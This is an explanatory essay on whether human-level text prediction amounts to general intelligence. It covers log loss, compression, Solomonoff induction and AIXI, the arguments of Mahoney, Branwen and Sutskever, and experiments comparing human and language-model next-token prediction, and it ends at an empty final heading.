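# Is text prediction AI-complete? Whether human-level text prediction implies general intelligence

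## What does it mean to call text prediction AI-complete?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the opening of a sentence, it produces a probability for every possible continuation, and anyone can score these predictions exactly. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude grew out of language models. AI researchers borrowed the term "AI-complete" rather loosely from the theory of computation. Calling text prediction AI-complete means claiming that predicting human text as well as possible is as hard as general intelligence, so a solution to either problem would also solve the other.

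### Next-token prediction

Language models read text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Next-token prediction means assigning a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. Suppose the text so far is "Anna boiled water for". A model might assign the following probabilities (the numbers are invented, and each word counts as one token):

| Next token | Probability | Loss if this token comes next |
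|---|---|---|
| tea | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| coffee | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| pasta | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| the | 1/16 | 4 bits |
| jealousy | 1/1,024 | 10 bits |
| all other tokens together | about 0.19 | depends on the token |

The loss is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. In the example, the loss is 1 bit if the next token is "tea" and 10 bits if it is "jealousy". Each halving of the probability adds one bit, and the loss is infinite if the model gave the token a probability of zero.

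Log loss, also called cross-entropy, is the average of these losses over a text. Suppose a model gives the five tokens of "Anna boiled water for tea" the probabilities 1/1,024, 1/512, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The losses are 10, 9, 2, 2 and 1 bits, for a total of 24 bits, or 4.8 bits per token. Different models split text into different tokens, so researchers who compare models with each other or with people often use bits per character instead. The sentence has 25 characters, including spaces, so the model's loss is 0.96 bits per character.

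Lower is better, but no predictor gets to zero on ordinary text, because nothing before the last word settles whether Anna wanted tea or pasta. The entropy of text is the lowest log loss that any predictor could reach, the unpredictability left over when it has used every pattern. If p stands for the true probabilities of the next token and q for the model's, the expected loss splits into two parts:

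−Σ p log q = −Σ p log p + Σ p log(p/q)

The first term on the right is the entropy. The second is the excess loss, which is never negative and is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. The model's average loss is therefore lowest when its probabilities match the real frequencies, and overconfidence raises it.

Next-token probabilities also fix the probability of every whole text. The reason is the chain rule of probability:

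P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The probability of a text is the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on through a final token that marks the end of the text. For Anna's five words the product is 1/2²⁴, or about one in 17 million, and the total loss of 24 bits is the same number on a logarithmic scale. The rule also works from the middle of a text onward. If the text opens with an exam question, the next-token probabilities determine how likely each possible answer is, including answers several pages long. To write an answer, a program draws a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

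### Reductions and completeness

Complexity theorists study how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, they usually consider a problem feasible if the number of steps needed to solve it is proportional to a polynomial in that size. They compare problems using reductions, which are quick procedures for turning any instance of one problem into an instance of another whose answer gives the answer to the original. For example, a university might need to fit its exams into ten time slots without a clash for any student. It can draw a dot for each exam, join two dots whenever some student sits both exams, and ask whether the dots can be coloured with ten colours so that no joined pair matches. Any program that solves colouring problems can therefore solve timetabling problems,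 so colouring is at least as hard as timetabling.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution to a "yes" case is quick to check, however long it takes to find. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. The second condition is needed because an NP-hard problem could lie far outside NP. Stephen Cook identified the first NP-complete problem in 1971, and Richard Karp published a list of 21 the next year, mostly by reducing problems already on the list to new ones. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

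### The borrowed term

Most accounts, including Yampolskiy's *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* (2012), credit the computer scientist Fanya Montalvo with coining "AI-complete" in the 1980s. Erik Mueller used the term in a 1987 dissertation on daydreaming, which he considered another problem whose solution would also solve all the others. By 1991 the term had entered the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, which defined an AI-complete problem simply as "just too hard". Its examples were seeing and using language as well as a human. All attempts "so far (1991)" had failed because of the context and intelligence that these tasks seemed to require. A later edition of the *AI-complete* entry has the same wording but gives the year as 2003.

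Stuart Shapiro gave the idea a more sober form in his *Encyclopedia of Artificial Intelligence* (1992). A later revision of his entry, *Artificial Intelligence*, calls an area AI-complete when solving its problem is equivalent to "producing a generally intelligent computer program". Shapiro argues that natural language qualifies because people have put virtually all human knowledge into language, or could, and because understanding language takes encyclopedic knowledge. He concludes that a complete language system would be a complete intelligent system. This is an early version of the argument about text prediction, but the conclusion doesn't follow, since a system might hold all that knowledge and still be unable to do much with it. Shapiro also counts vision as AI-complete, but only if "interpreting" an image is defined broadly enough.

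Neither premise supplies a reduction, but the mathematician Timothy Chow proposed a definition of AI-completeness that doesn't require one in *AI-completeness* (2007), a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics. He called a problem AI-complete if the methods that produced a solver for it would also produce a solver for any other problem that takes intelligence, even if the first solver were of no direct use on the second problem. Noughts and crosses fails this test because the methods used to solve it don't show how to do original mathematics. Chow guessed that Go would fail too, at a time when Go programs were, in his words, "still hopelessly bad". John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, replied in a post also titled *AI-completeness* (2007) that the notion was worthwhile even though nobody had proved anything to be AI-complete.

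### Attempts at a formal definition

Some researchers were by then trying to supply what McCarthy found missing. In *Towards a theory of AI completeness*, Shahaf and Amir (2007) extended the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, with a human whom the machine may consult. They then measured a problem by how much work the human and the machine must each do to solve it. In a conversation of n sentences, for example, the machine consults the human n times, and if the human remembers what has been said, each does work proportional to n. If the human forgets and the machine has to resend the whole conversation at every turn, the machine's work grows with n². The human's work also grows with n² if they must reread everything each time. This is a useful way to sort problems by how much of the work still falls to a person, but it falls well short of proving that one problem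 contains all the others.

Yampolskiy defines AI-completeness formally, using a hypothetical "human oracle", a function that takes in a string of text or data and returns whatever the best human mind for that problem would return. An AI problem is any problem the oracle can solve, and it is AI-complete if every other AI problem can be converted into it in polynomial time. His first example of an AI-complete problem is the Turing test, in which a judge converses in writing with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person. Any AI problem can be converted into a Turing test by posing it to the test-taker as a question and reading the solution from the reply. Question answering is also AI-complete, provided that a question may refer back to earlier ones. Chess is not, because a chessboard can't hold enough information to encode an arbitrary question.

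This proof depends mostly on its definitions, and it has a gap. The oracle answers as well as the best human in each field, but a machine passes Turing's test by being hard to tell from a person. Most people asked to prove a theorem in number theory would say they had no idea how, so a machine that gave the same reply would pass the test without proving the theorem.

No formal class of AI-complete problems has been generally accepted, and there are good reasons to doubt that one will be. A complexity class needs a fixed collection of exactly stated problems, and AI has never had one. Mallery (1988), in *Thinking About Foreign Policy*, observed that the field had no generally accepted definition of intelligence, and Shapiro observed that nobody has well-defined criteria for whether a person, let alone a program, understands a language. Polynomial time is also a poor fit, because it describes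 how work grows as inputs grow without limit, but people can only cope with inputs up to some length. For a finite set of inputs, a big enough table of answers counts as an efficient solution. In practice, as LessWrong's *AI Complete* page puts it, people mostly use the term to convey the "qualitative difficulty" of a problem. Text prediction has one advantage over most candidates because log loss measures exactly how well a predictor is doing.

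### What became of the listed problems

Machine translation was a favourite candidate for an AI-complete problem. Joe Shipman, replying to Chow in another post titled *AI-completeness* (2007), suggested that a computer able to match a top-rank human translator on arbitrary texts would probably have general intelligence, and Yampolskiy listed translation as a strong candidate in 2012. Large language models now translate routinely. In an OECD publication, Yvette Graham describes how developers train one such model and then adapt it, with fairly little extra data, to tasks including translation, question answering and speech recognition.

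One could conclude that translation was never AI-complete, that the systems which do it well are generally intelligent, or that Shipman's "arbitrary texts" sets a higher bar than routine use does. Which of these is right depends partly on what "AI-complete" means. It can be a forecast that nobody will solve the problem before general intelligence arrives, or a claim that a solution could be turned into general intelligence. There is no obvious way to get a new theorem out of a program that only translates English into Chinese, however well it does so, so translation does poorly as a reduction. It does much better on Chow's looser test. Researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation. Although a translator built with it could only translate, the method carried over to many other tasks.

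### The two directions

To call text prediction AI-complete is to make two claims, and one could be true without the other. Both depend on what "general intelligence" means. A workable definition is the ability to do the whole range of cognitive tasks that people do, including unfamiliar ones, at about human level. There are other definitions, and people dispute all of them.

The forward direction is the claim that human-level text prediction implies general intelligence. It corresponds to hardness, meaning that every cognitive task reduces to text prediction. One writes the task as the opening of a text, has the predictor continue it, and reads the solution from the continuation. The reduction fails if some tasks cannot be written as text, or if the most likely continuation of a hard question is the kind of wrong answer people usually give.

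The reverse direction, that general intelligence implies human-level text prediction, corresponds to membership, which requires that a general intelligence can do text prediction. Being able to write and speak doesn't guarantee this, because producing one's own sentences is a different skill from putting accurate probabilities on someone else's next word. In Yampolskiy's treatment, programming meets the first condition but not membership. He counts it as AI-hard because one could set the assignment "write a program that replies to this judge as a person would", but not as AI-complete because some programming assignments are beyond any human. Text prediction may also be AI-hard without being AI-complete, and Matt Mahoney, a researcher in data compression, called it "AI-hard".

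Whether text prediction is AI-complete depends on how good the prediction has to be. A perfect predictor, with no excess loss, is a mathematical ideal that perhaps no physical machine could run. A feasible machine, learning from a finite amount of text, will fall short of it. Commercial assistants such as ChatGPT differ further because they start as text predictors and then go through more training, much of it by reward for good results. A theorem about perfect prediction may therefore have little bearing on them.

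## How does the argument from text prediction to general intelligence run?

Matt Mahoney made the forward argument for the ideal case, a machine that predicts text perfectly. In *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (1999), he proposed measuring AI progress by how well programs compress English instead of by the Turing test. He gave the reasoning at greater length in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, which he last updated in 2009.

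### Answering questions with a perfect predictor

Let P(s) be the probability that people produce the string s, which may be anything from a word to a long conversation. Mahoney supposes a machine that can compute P(s) for every string. Given a question q, the machine can then work out the probability of any answer a:

P(a | q) = P(qa) / P(q)

Here qa is the question followed by the answer, and P(q) is the probability that a conversation opens with q. Suppose a judge in a Turing test asks for the capital of Australia. In this made-up example, one conversation in a million opens with that question, and 60% of people answer "Canberra", 30% "Sydney" and 10% something else. Then P(q) is one in a million, P(qa) for "Canberra" is 0.6 in a million, and P(qa)/P(q) is 0.6. The machine draws its answer using these probabilities, so it answers "Canberra" with the same probability as a person does.

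The same calculation works later in the conversation, because q can be everything said so far. If the machine has answered "Sydney", its later answers will be those of someone who thinks the capital is Sydney. Its whole conversation has the same distribution as a person's, so a judge can tell the machine from a person only by luck.

Mahoney's proof assumes that the judge and the human contestant share the distribution P, so they would answer any question in the same way and the judge would notice an answer that neither would give. Real people differ, but he argues that dropping the assumption only helps the machine. A judge who expects people to vary will attribute small oddities to normal variation, and a judge who can't recognise an unlikely answer will let it pass. The argument also survives differences between people because P can describe a whole population. P is then a mixture of individuals,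 and each answer shifts the mixture towards the people who would have given it, so a machine that predicts the population perfectly comes across as one member of it rather than a blend of them all.

Passing the test doesn't require a perfect predictor, though, and this is why Mahoney concluded in 1999 that optimal compression is harder than the Turing test. Write L for the human's distribution of answers, M for the machine's and J for the judge's expectations. In his account the machine wins if its answers surprise the judge less, on average, than the human's do:

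−Σ M log J < −Σ L log J

If a judge's expectations are exactly right, so that J = L, people's answers to the question about Australia carry 1.3 bits of surprise on average. A machine that always replies "Canberra" averages 0.74 bits, so it wins. As a predictor, however, the same machine gives "Sydney" a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite as soon as somebody says "Sydney". If it hedged, with 98% on "Canberra" and 1% on each alternative, its loss would still average 2.7 bits per answer. The lowest possible average is 1.3 bits, which it can reach only by matching the true distribution, so that M = L.

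"Harder" here means that the target is stricter, and it isn't obvious that hitting it takes more intelligence. In the example, the predictor must also know how many people wrongly say "Sydney". The result also depends on how the judge decides, since a judge who counted mistakes over fifty questions might well catch a machine that made none.

Mahoney's machine, like the test-taker in Yampolskiy's proof, is only as able and truthful as the people it imitates. That still meets a human-level standard of general intelligence. But to get the right answer instead of the popular one, a user has to write a prompt that right answers usually follow, such as the heading of an answer key.

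### Why prediction and compression are the same problem

Mahoney wrote about compression because a good predictor is also a good compressor. A lossless compressor encodes a text as a shorter string of bits from which another program can recover the text exactly. Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, turns any predictor into such a compressor.

Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the words "Anna boiled water for" and run the same language model. The sender divides the numbers from 0 to 1 among the possible next tokens, giving each a stretch as long as its probability. "Tea", with probability 1/2, gets the stretch from 0 to 1/2, and "coffee", with probability 1/8, gets the stretch from 1/2 to 5/8. If the next word is "coffee", the sender divides that word's stretch in the same way among the tokens that could follow. A full stop with probability 1/2 gets the first half, from 1/2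 to 9/16. In binary, that half runs from 0.1000 up to 0.1001, so every number in it starts with 0.1000, and the sender transmits 1000. The receiver finds that 0.1000 lies in the stretch for "coffee" and in the part of it for the full stop, and so recovers both tokens.

The message is four bits long, exactly the model's loss of three bits for "coffee" plus one for the full stop. The likelier ending "tea." would get the stretch from 0 to 1/4 (if the full stop again has probability 1/2) and take two bits, 00. Most stretches don't correspond exactly to a whole number of bits, but rounding adds at most two bits to the message for an entire text, however long it is. Lowering a model's log loss therefore amounts to shortening its compressed files.

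Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, tried this with the large models of the time. Llama 2, a model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, compared with 32.3% for the standard program gzip. Chinchilla, a larger model that Google DeepMind had trained mainly on text, compressed patches of photographs to 43.4%, compared with 58.5% for the image format PNG. It compressed recorded speech to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for the audio format FLAC. This is some evidence that training on text gives a predictor skills that carry over to other data. But the receiver also needs a copy of the model to decompress the file. Llama 2 takes up 14 gigabytes, so the compressed Wikipedia file is 14 times as big as the original if the model is included.

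One can also turn a compressor into a predictor by assigning probability 2⁻ⁿ to a text that it compresses to n bits. To predict the next token, one adds each candidate to the text and measures how much longer the compressed file gets. Delétang and colleagues acknowledged that this works less well in practice, and Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) have since explained why in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*. They require every program to run in polynomial time, and they call a compressor monotone if it preserves alphabetical order, so that alphabetically earlier texts get earlier codes. Any efficient predictor can be turned into an efficient monotone compressor that is at most two bits worse over a complete text, and any efficient monotone compressor can be turned into an efficient predictor that is no worse.

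Without monotonicity the second half fails, provided that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most cryptographers believe they exist. For example, a file might contain a long run of random-looking digits, followed by the short password that generated them. A compressor can read the whole file and store only the password. A predictor has to go from left to right, so it must guess every digit before it sees the password. Mazor and colleagues prove that in such cases a compressor can be perfect while every efficient predictor has an excess loss that grows in proportion to the length of the text. Good compression therefore doesn't always give good prediction when computing time is limited. This failure doesn't affect compressors based on arithmetic coding, because arithmetic coding is monotone.

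People are intelligent but can't compress a text file in their heads, which seems to count against linking compression to intelligence. Mahoney replies that compression has two parts. The hard part is judging that "roses are red" is more likely than "roses are rod", which people do easily. The other part is assigning codes, which requires the sender and receiver to have exactly the same probabilities. Two computers can run identical copies of a program, but two people never agree exactly, and even one person's expectations change from day to day. In experiments in 1999, Mahoney took a Thomas Hardy novel and swapped letters within words, then pairs of words, then pairs of phrases, to disrupt its spelling, grammar and sense separately. The better compressors made more use of grammar and sense, which fits his account. Even so, the best of the seven programs he tested needed 1.94 bits per character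 on the novel, while experiments with human guessers had put the entropy of English at no more than 1.3 bits per character.

### Solomonoff, Hutter and the prize

Mahoney's machine starts with P already in hand. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff had described a predictor that could learn it. The method takes every predictor that one could write as a computer program and averages their predictions, giving a program q of length ℓ(q) bits the weight 2^−ℓ(q):

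S(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(q) q(x)

Here q(x) is the probability that program q gives to the text x. No single term can exceed the whole sum, so S(x) is at least 2^−ℓ(q) q(x) for every q. Taking logarithms gives a guarantee:

−log₂ S(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + ℓ(q)

So over a text of any length, Solomonoff's predictor loses at most ℓ(q) bits more than program q does. If a program of 10 million bits captured everything predictable in human writing, Solomonoff's predictor, starting from nothing, would lose at most 10 million bits more than that program in total. Over a trillion characters, that is at most 0.00001 bits per character. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proves that other predictors can outperform an idealised version of the method only by having information about the data built in from the start.

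If some program describes how people write, a nearly perfect text predictor therefore exists mathematically, but nobody can run it. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, explains that computing S(x) means adding up the weights of all the programs that ever produce x, and no general method can tell which programs still running will eventually produce it. S(x) can only be approximated from below as more programs finish.

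Marcus Hutter extended the idea from predicting to acting. His AIXI, described in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, is an imaginary agent in an unknown environment. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. It considers every program that could be generating its observations and rewards, giving more weight to shorter programs. It then works out how much reward each possible course of action would bring on average across these programs, and takes the next step of the best one. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter called this a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem, but granted that it is more a definition than an algorithm.

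Mahoney cites Hutter for the claim that compression is equivalent to general intelligence. He summarises Hutter's theorem as showing that an agent does best by assuming that the shortest program consistent with its experience controls its environment. This is too strong. Hutter's agent, AIXI, averages over all the consistent programs rather than assuming the shortest is correct. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the same weighting of environments, though others may do better in particular environments. AIXI can also perform badly if the weighting is poorly chosen. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a "dogmatic prior", which gives high probability to worlds where any departure from a fixed routine ends all reward forever. With this prior, AIXI keeps to the routine as long as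 the routine yields tolerable reward, so it never discovers that other actions are harmless.

AIXI needs predictions of what each possible action would lead to, a reward to maximize, and unlimited computation to search through its options. A text predictor supplies only the probabilities of what people will write next. The theorem does not involve text, but it does support the view that prediction is the main ingredient of intelligent action, because AIXI is a perfect predictor of the right kind with goals and planning added. Extending that conclusion to a predictor of Wikipedia requires a separate argument.

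Hutter backs that separate argument by funding a prize of nominally €500,000 for compressing enwik9, a gigabyte of Wikipedia text from 2006. A program that beats the record by some percentage wins that percentage of the money. The decompressor's size counts towards the total, so nobody can win by hiding a copy of Wikipedia inside it. The rule also excludes large pretrained networks such as Llama 2.

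The FAQ of the Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest* makes the case with a Wikipedia passage about HTML from which twelve words are missing. Pattern matching is enough to guess that "HTML" and "XML" go before "documents", but filling in "represented" takes some English, "two" requires counting the items in a list, and "SGML" requires knowledge of markup languages. The FAQ argues that because enwik9, the contest's text file, holds about as much non-visual knowledge as an average adult, a program that compressed it better than a human can would be something that "most would agree constitutes AGI". Mahoney, who runs a benchmark on the same file, is more careful. He says nobody knows whether the benchmark will lead to AI. In his view, matching human prediction would solve the problem of building a language model, but making one useful for a particular purpose is a different job.

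### The argument in the age of language models

Mahoney and Hutter wrote about ideal predictors at a time when real ones were poor. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, came to the question through practical work. In 2015 his team began building the models that suggest the next word on Android phones. He recalls in *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), a book published online by Antikythera, that everybody expected such models to stay mediocre because they understood text prediction to be AI-complete. One of his examples is the sentence "In stacked pennies, the height of Mount Kilimanjaro is ___". Completing it requires knowing the mountain's height and a penny's thickness, then dividing one by the other, which gives about 3.9 million for American pennies. In another example, Jen hasn't left the house for days since her dog died, "so her friends decided to ___". Completing this one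 requires working out what her friends think she is feeling and what they would do about it.

He imagines giving each sentence five plausible endings and scoring a model on whether it assigns the highest probability to the right one. Any test expressible in words could take this form, including bar exams, programming tests and tests of moral judgment. Next-word prediction therefore includes every task that people can do at a keyboard. He admits that "at a keyboard" is an enormous caveat, but such tasks still include everything an office worker could do from home during the pandemic.

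Agüera y Arcas goes much further. He asks whether intelligence is a side effect of solving prediction or equivalent to it, and his book "posits the latter". LaMDA, a Google language model from 2021 that could hold a conversation, persuaded him. He told MIT's Poggio Lab in 2026 that he "absolutely did not expect next-token prediction to solve general intelligence", and that LaMDA could already write short working functions that weren't in its training data and explain why a joke was funny. He also takes a functional view of the mind, in which anything that behaves intelligently under every test is intelligent.

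The two steps need different support. The claim that prediction contains all keyboard tasks follows from how the tasks can be phrased, and it holds whether or not any machine is good at them. The equivalence claim is about what intelligence is. Someone could accept that a perfect predictor would pass every written test and still think that intelligence also involves wanting things, acting and learning from the results. Agüera y Arcas answers that choosing an action involves predicting the futures that different actions lead to, and is therefore a form of prediction. That fits AIXI well, but next-word prediction is narrower.

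Williamson (2026), in *AI and humanity's long conversation*, gives an especially clear example from mathematics. He hides one symbol in a proof from a graduate textbook on algebraic geometry. Any mathematician can see that the symbol must name a point, but only a reader who follows the geometry on the previous page can be nearly certain which point. He concludes that a system which is very good at next-token prediction "necessarily has some sort of understanding". The qualifier "some sort of" is apt, since a program could follow this proof and still be unable to work out what to do for Jen.

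These examples show that good prediction requires understanding, but not that training a predictor will produce it. The essayist Gwern Branwen took up that question in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), which he wrote after OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model 117 times the size of its predecessor. In what he calls the pretraining thesis, he argues that "nothing less than true understanding will suffice for ideal prediction". People constantly produce text that depends on logic, cause and effect, and history. On this view, a model that learns to predict such text starts with the frequencies of letters, then learns words, which words tend to occur together, and grammar. Once the easy patterns run out, the remaining errors are things like ice cream that "melts" in the freezer, or a character who is alive on one page and dead a few sentences later. These errors add very little to the average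 loss, but training keeps pushing the loss down, and the only way left to lower it is to correct them.

Branwen also suggests why a model wouldn't just memorise. A table of several thousand sums is easier to learn than a procedure for addition, so a model may learn the table early in training. But no table can hold all the arithmetic on the internet. With enough examples, the simplest way to predict them well is to use the procedure for addition.

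Branwen had known the thesis for years without believing it. He calls it "logically impeccable", but it felt to him like a magic trick, and he thought it might turn out like AIXI, correct but useless. Learning to reason might have taken more text than exists or models too large to build, or a model might have gone on absorbing surface facts forever. GPT-3 changed his mind because it had learned to pick up new tasks from a few examples, despite being trained only to predict text. This is evidence that the pressure he describes is real, but it is not enough to establish how far the pressure goes. Branwen said in 2020 that neither he nor anyone he knew of could tell what a further drop in loss would bring.

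The best-known illustration comes from Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, who gave it in a public conversation with NVIDIA's Jensen Huang in March 2023. In the transcript *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever (2023)*, he asks the audience to imagine a detective novel with a complicated plot, many characters and confusing clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and says he will reveal who committed the crime, "and that person's name is". The task is to predict the next word. Sutskever argued that the better a model predicts such words, the better it understands the text.

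With eight equally likely suspects, a reader who has followed nothing can only give each a probability of 1/8, for a loss of 3 bits. A reader who has solved the case and puts 90% on the right name loses 0.15 bits. The clues help because the novelist knew who the murderer was and planted them accordingly, so the name reflects facts that the text hasn't stated. Sutskever makes the same point about text in general when he calls it "a projection of the world", a phrase that NVIDIA's *AI Opener* also reports. But a model trained on a thousand detective novels might learn to give a higher probability to whichever helpful character has the best alibi, which would cut its loss by about a bit without using the clues.

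A month later, in Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI [Entire Talk]* (2023), Sutskever made a more modest claim. He said it is hard to define what it means for a neural network to understand something, but easy to measure and reduce its prediction error. As he put it, "We want understanding, but we can optimize prediction." On this account, prediction is a proxy for understanding, which leaves open how well prediction tracks it.

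### What the argument needs

For a real machine to get from text prediction to general intelligence, six conditions have to hold.

1. **People can pose the tasks as text.** Exams, programming and most office work qualify. Agüera y Arcas's own exceptions are walking the dog and folding laundry. How much they matter depends on whether one counts controlling a body as a cognitive task.

2. **The predictor's error is small where it matters.** A perfect predictor meets this condition by definition. But most tokens are easy, so an imperfect one could have a low average loss and still do badly on the few words that contain the answer, such as the name of the murderer.

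3. **A feasible machine can compute the predictions.** Mahoney simply assumes that his machine has P(s), and no computer can run Solomonoff's predictor. Some texts also make heavy demands in a single step. If a text gives a very large number and then lists its prime factors, predicting the list means factoring the number.

4. **The text carries enough information.** Mahoney thinks that anything a verbal test can examine is also something one can learn verbally. Even if he is right, the text that people have actually written is finite, and it may contain too few examples of the hardest kinds of reasoning for a model to learn from.

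5. **Training yields the processes behind the text, and not shortcuts.** A model that has learned addition and one that has memorised a huge number of sums may have almost the same loss on ordinary text. They come apart on unfamiliar problems, which general intelligence has to cover. Branwen's argument is that shortcuts lose out when the text is varied enough, and that is a claim about how networks learn, not a theorem.

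6. **Someone can put the predictor to use.** A list of probabilities doesn't answer a question or finish a project. Somebody has to find an opening that good work is likely to follow, or else train the model further. Sutskever told Huang that pretraining teaches a network how a random piece of internet text would continue, which is not the same as being truthful or helpful, and that getting those qualities "requires additional training".

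## How well do humans predict text, and does general intelligence imply that skill?

Whether general intelligence implies human-level text prediction depends on what "human-level" means. The implication looks true by definition, since people set the standard for both. But although people write fluently, in researchers' tests they predict somebody else's text less well than quite small language models do.

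### Guessing and betting on letters

In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described a guessing game in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*. A player reads the text so far and guesses the next symbol until they get it right. The text has no capitals or punctuation, so each symbol is one of 26 letters or a space. In one passage of 102 symbols, a player got 79 on the first guess and 8 on the second, and needed more than five guesses for 8.

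The numbers of guesses contain all the information in the passage. An identical twin of the player, who would make the same guesses in the same order, could turn the numbers back into the text. By counting how often each number occurs, Shannon could therefore put bounds on the entropy of the text. If qᵢ is the share of symbols that take i guesses and H is the entropy per symbol, then for a player who always guesses in the best order:

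Σ i(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ H ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

For example, suppose a player gets 80% of the letters on the first guess and the other 20% on the second. If every letter was an 80–20 choice between two candidates, the entropy is 0.72 bits per letter. If instead 60% of the letters were certain and the other 40% were 50–50 choices, the player would get the same score by guessing half of those choices right the first time, but the entropy would be only 0.4 bits. The entropy could be anywhere between these two values, because the guesses don't show how confident the player was.

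Shannon took his main samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson and let the person guessing use a dictionary and tables of letter frequencies. Given 100 letters of context, that person got the next one on the first guess 80% of the time. From the guessing results, Shannon estimated the entropy at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, but he warned that the sampling error was considerable. The lower bound also assumes ideal guessing, which people don't manage, though his rough calculations suggested that this had little effect.

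Cover and King (1978), in *A convergent gambling estimate of the entropy of English*, got at confidence directly by having players bet. The player divides their capital among the 27 symbols, and whatever they put on the right one comes back multiplied by 27. If they bet in proportion to their probabilities, each round multiplies their capital by 27 times the probability they gave to the right symbol. Starting from 1, the capital after n rounds is Sₙ, and the player's log loss in bits per character is:

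log₂ 27 − (1/n) log₂ Sₙ

A player who spreads the money evenly always keeps the same amount and has a prediction loss of 4.75 bits per character. One who always puts half the money on the right symbol multiplies it by 13.5 each round and has a loss of 1 bit. Twelve people bet on 75 characters from the Jefferson biography, taking about five hours each. Their average loss was 1.59 bits per character, and the best of them reached 1.29. Cover and King estimated the entropy of English at about 1.3 bits per character.

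Mahoney considers that estimate too high, because people overrate unlikely events and bet too much on them. In *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, he simulated Shannon's game with computer models and put the entropy at about 1 bit per character. If he is right, even patient bettors with statistical aids had an excess loss of several tenths of a bit per character.

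### People against language models

For a while, the common view was that people predicted text better than machines. A 2020 presentation by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro put human perplexity at 12 per word and GPT-3's at 20.5. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the log loss, so these figures correspond to 3.6 and 4.4 bits. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) traced the human figure to an experiment in which people rated how human some sentences looked, rather than predicting text. The experimenters had fitted a curve relating these ratings to the perplexity of some weak models, then extended it far beyond the best of those models to estimate human perplexity.

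Shlegeris and colleagues had people and models play the same game instead. Sixty people guessed each next token in random passages of web text, seeing the right answer after each guess. Over 18,530 guesses they averaged 29% correct, while GPT-3 got 56%. GPT-Neo-125M, an open model with less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, did better than every player. Practice made little difference. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took roughly five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

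Some of the gap comes from how the models split up text, which the players hadn't studied. The next token is often a fragment of a word. The gap was much smaller on tokens that were whole words, about 62% of the total. This could be because fragments were hard for the players to predict. It could also be because limiting the comparison to whole words removed many rare names, and models have far more information than any person about how often rare names occur.

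Log loss also depends on the whole set of probabilities, so the share of correct first guesses doesn't measure it. Nobody can write down 50,000 probabilities for every token, so a second experiment estimated people's loss indirectly. Fifty-four people saw a prompt and two tokens, one that had really come next and one generated by GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter model. They chose one of eleven values between 1% and 99% as the probability that a particular token was real. Each answer shows how likely the person thinks one token is relative to the other.

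These ratios are enough to recover the probabilities, because probabilities add up to one. In the "Anna boiled water for" example, if a player thinks coffee and pasta are each a quarter as likely as tea, and the ratios for all tokens (including tea itself) add up to 2, then the player's probability for tea is 1/2. Instead of asking about every token, Shlegeris and colleagues sampled a few alternatives from GPT-2 small and weighted them to stand in for the rest. They also designed the scoring so that players would do best by reporting their own ratios, not by trying to spot the machine's token.

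People came out worse than GPT-2 small. When Shlegeris and colleagues tried the method on models whose loss they knew, it was off by at most about half a bit, and the gap between people and models was much larger than that. But the estimate rests on only 120 prompts and assumes all players had the same probabilities. Some players found the scoring hard to follow, and log loss heavily penalizes anyone who says 99% too often. So people scored poorly partly because they failed to put numbers on what they know. That doesn't explain their results in the first experiment, where they only had to name the most likely token. It also doesn't explain an earlier study by Goldstein and colleagues, cited by Shlegeris and colleagues, in which the pooled guesses of 50 people were right 28% of the time on a podcast transcript, against 36% for GPT-2.

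People can predict text less accurately than a model that writes much worse than they do, because writing and predicting are different skills. A predictor has to allow for other people's spelling habits, the names they might mention and the boilerplate at the bottom of a web page, none of which has much to do with whether the text makes sense.

*To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) argues that mainstream language models now predict the next word so much better than people do that they have become less useful as models of human reading. It attributes this lead to the models' memory of both their training text and the exact words earlier in the passage. In *Clozing the Gap*, Nair and Oh (2026) compared models with the cloze task, in which people fill in the next word of a sentence. Model probabilities predicted the effort of reading a word better than people's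 answers did. One reason is that a few dozen answers are too few to measure small probabilities. The models also distinguish better between words with similar meanings and give more accurate probabilities to rare words. These advantages help with prediction, but a person could lack all of them and still be intelligent.

### How much lower the loss could go

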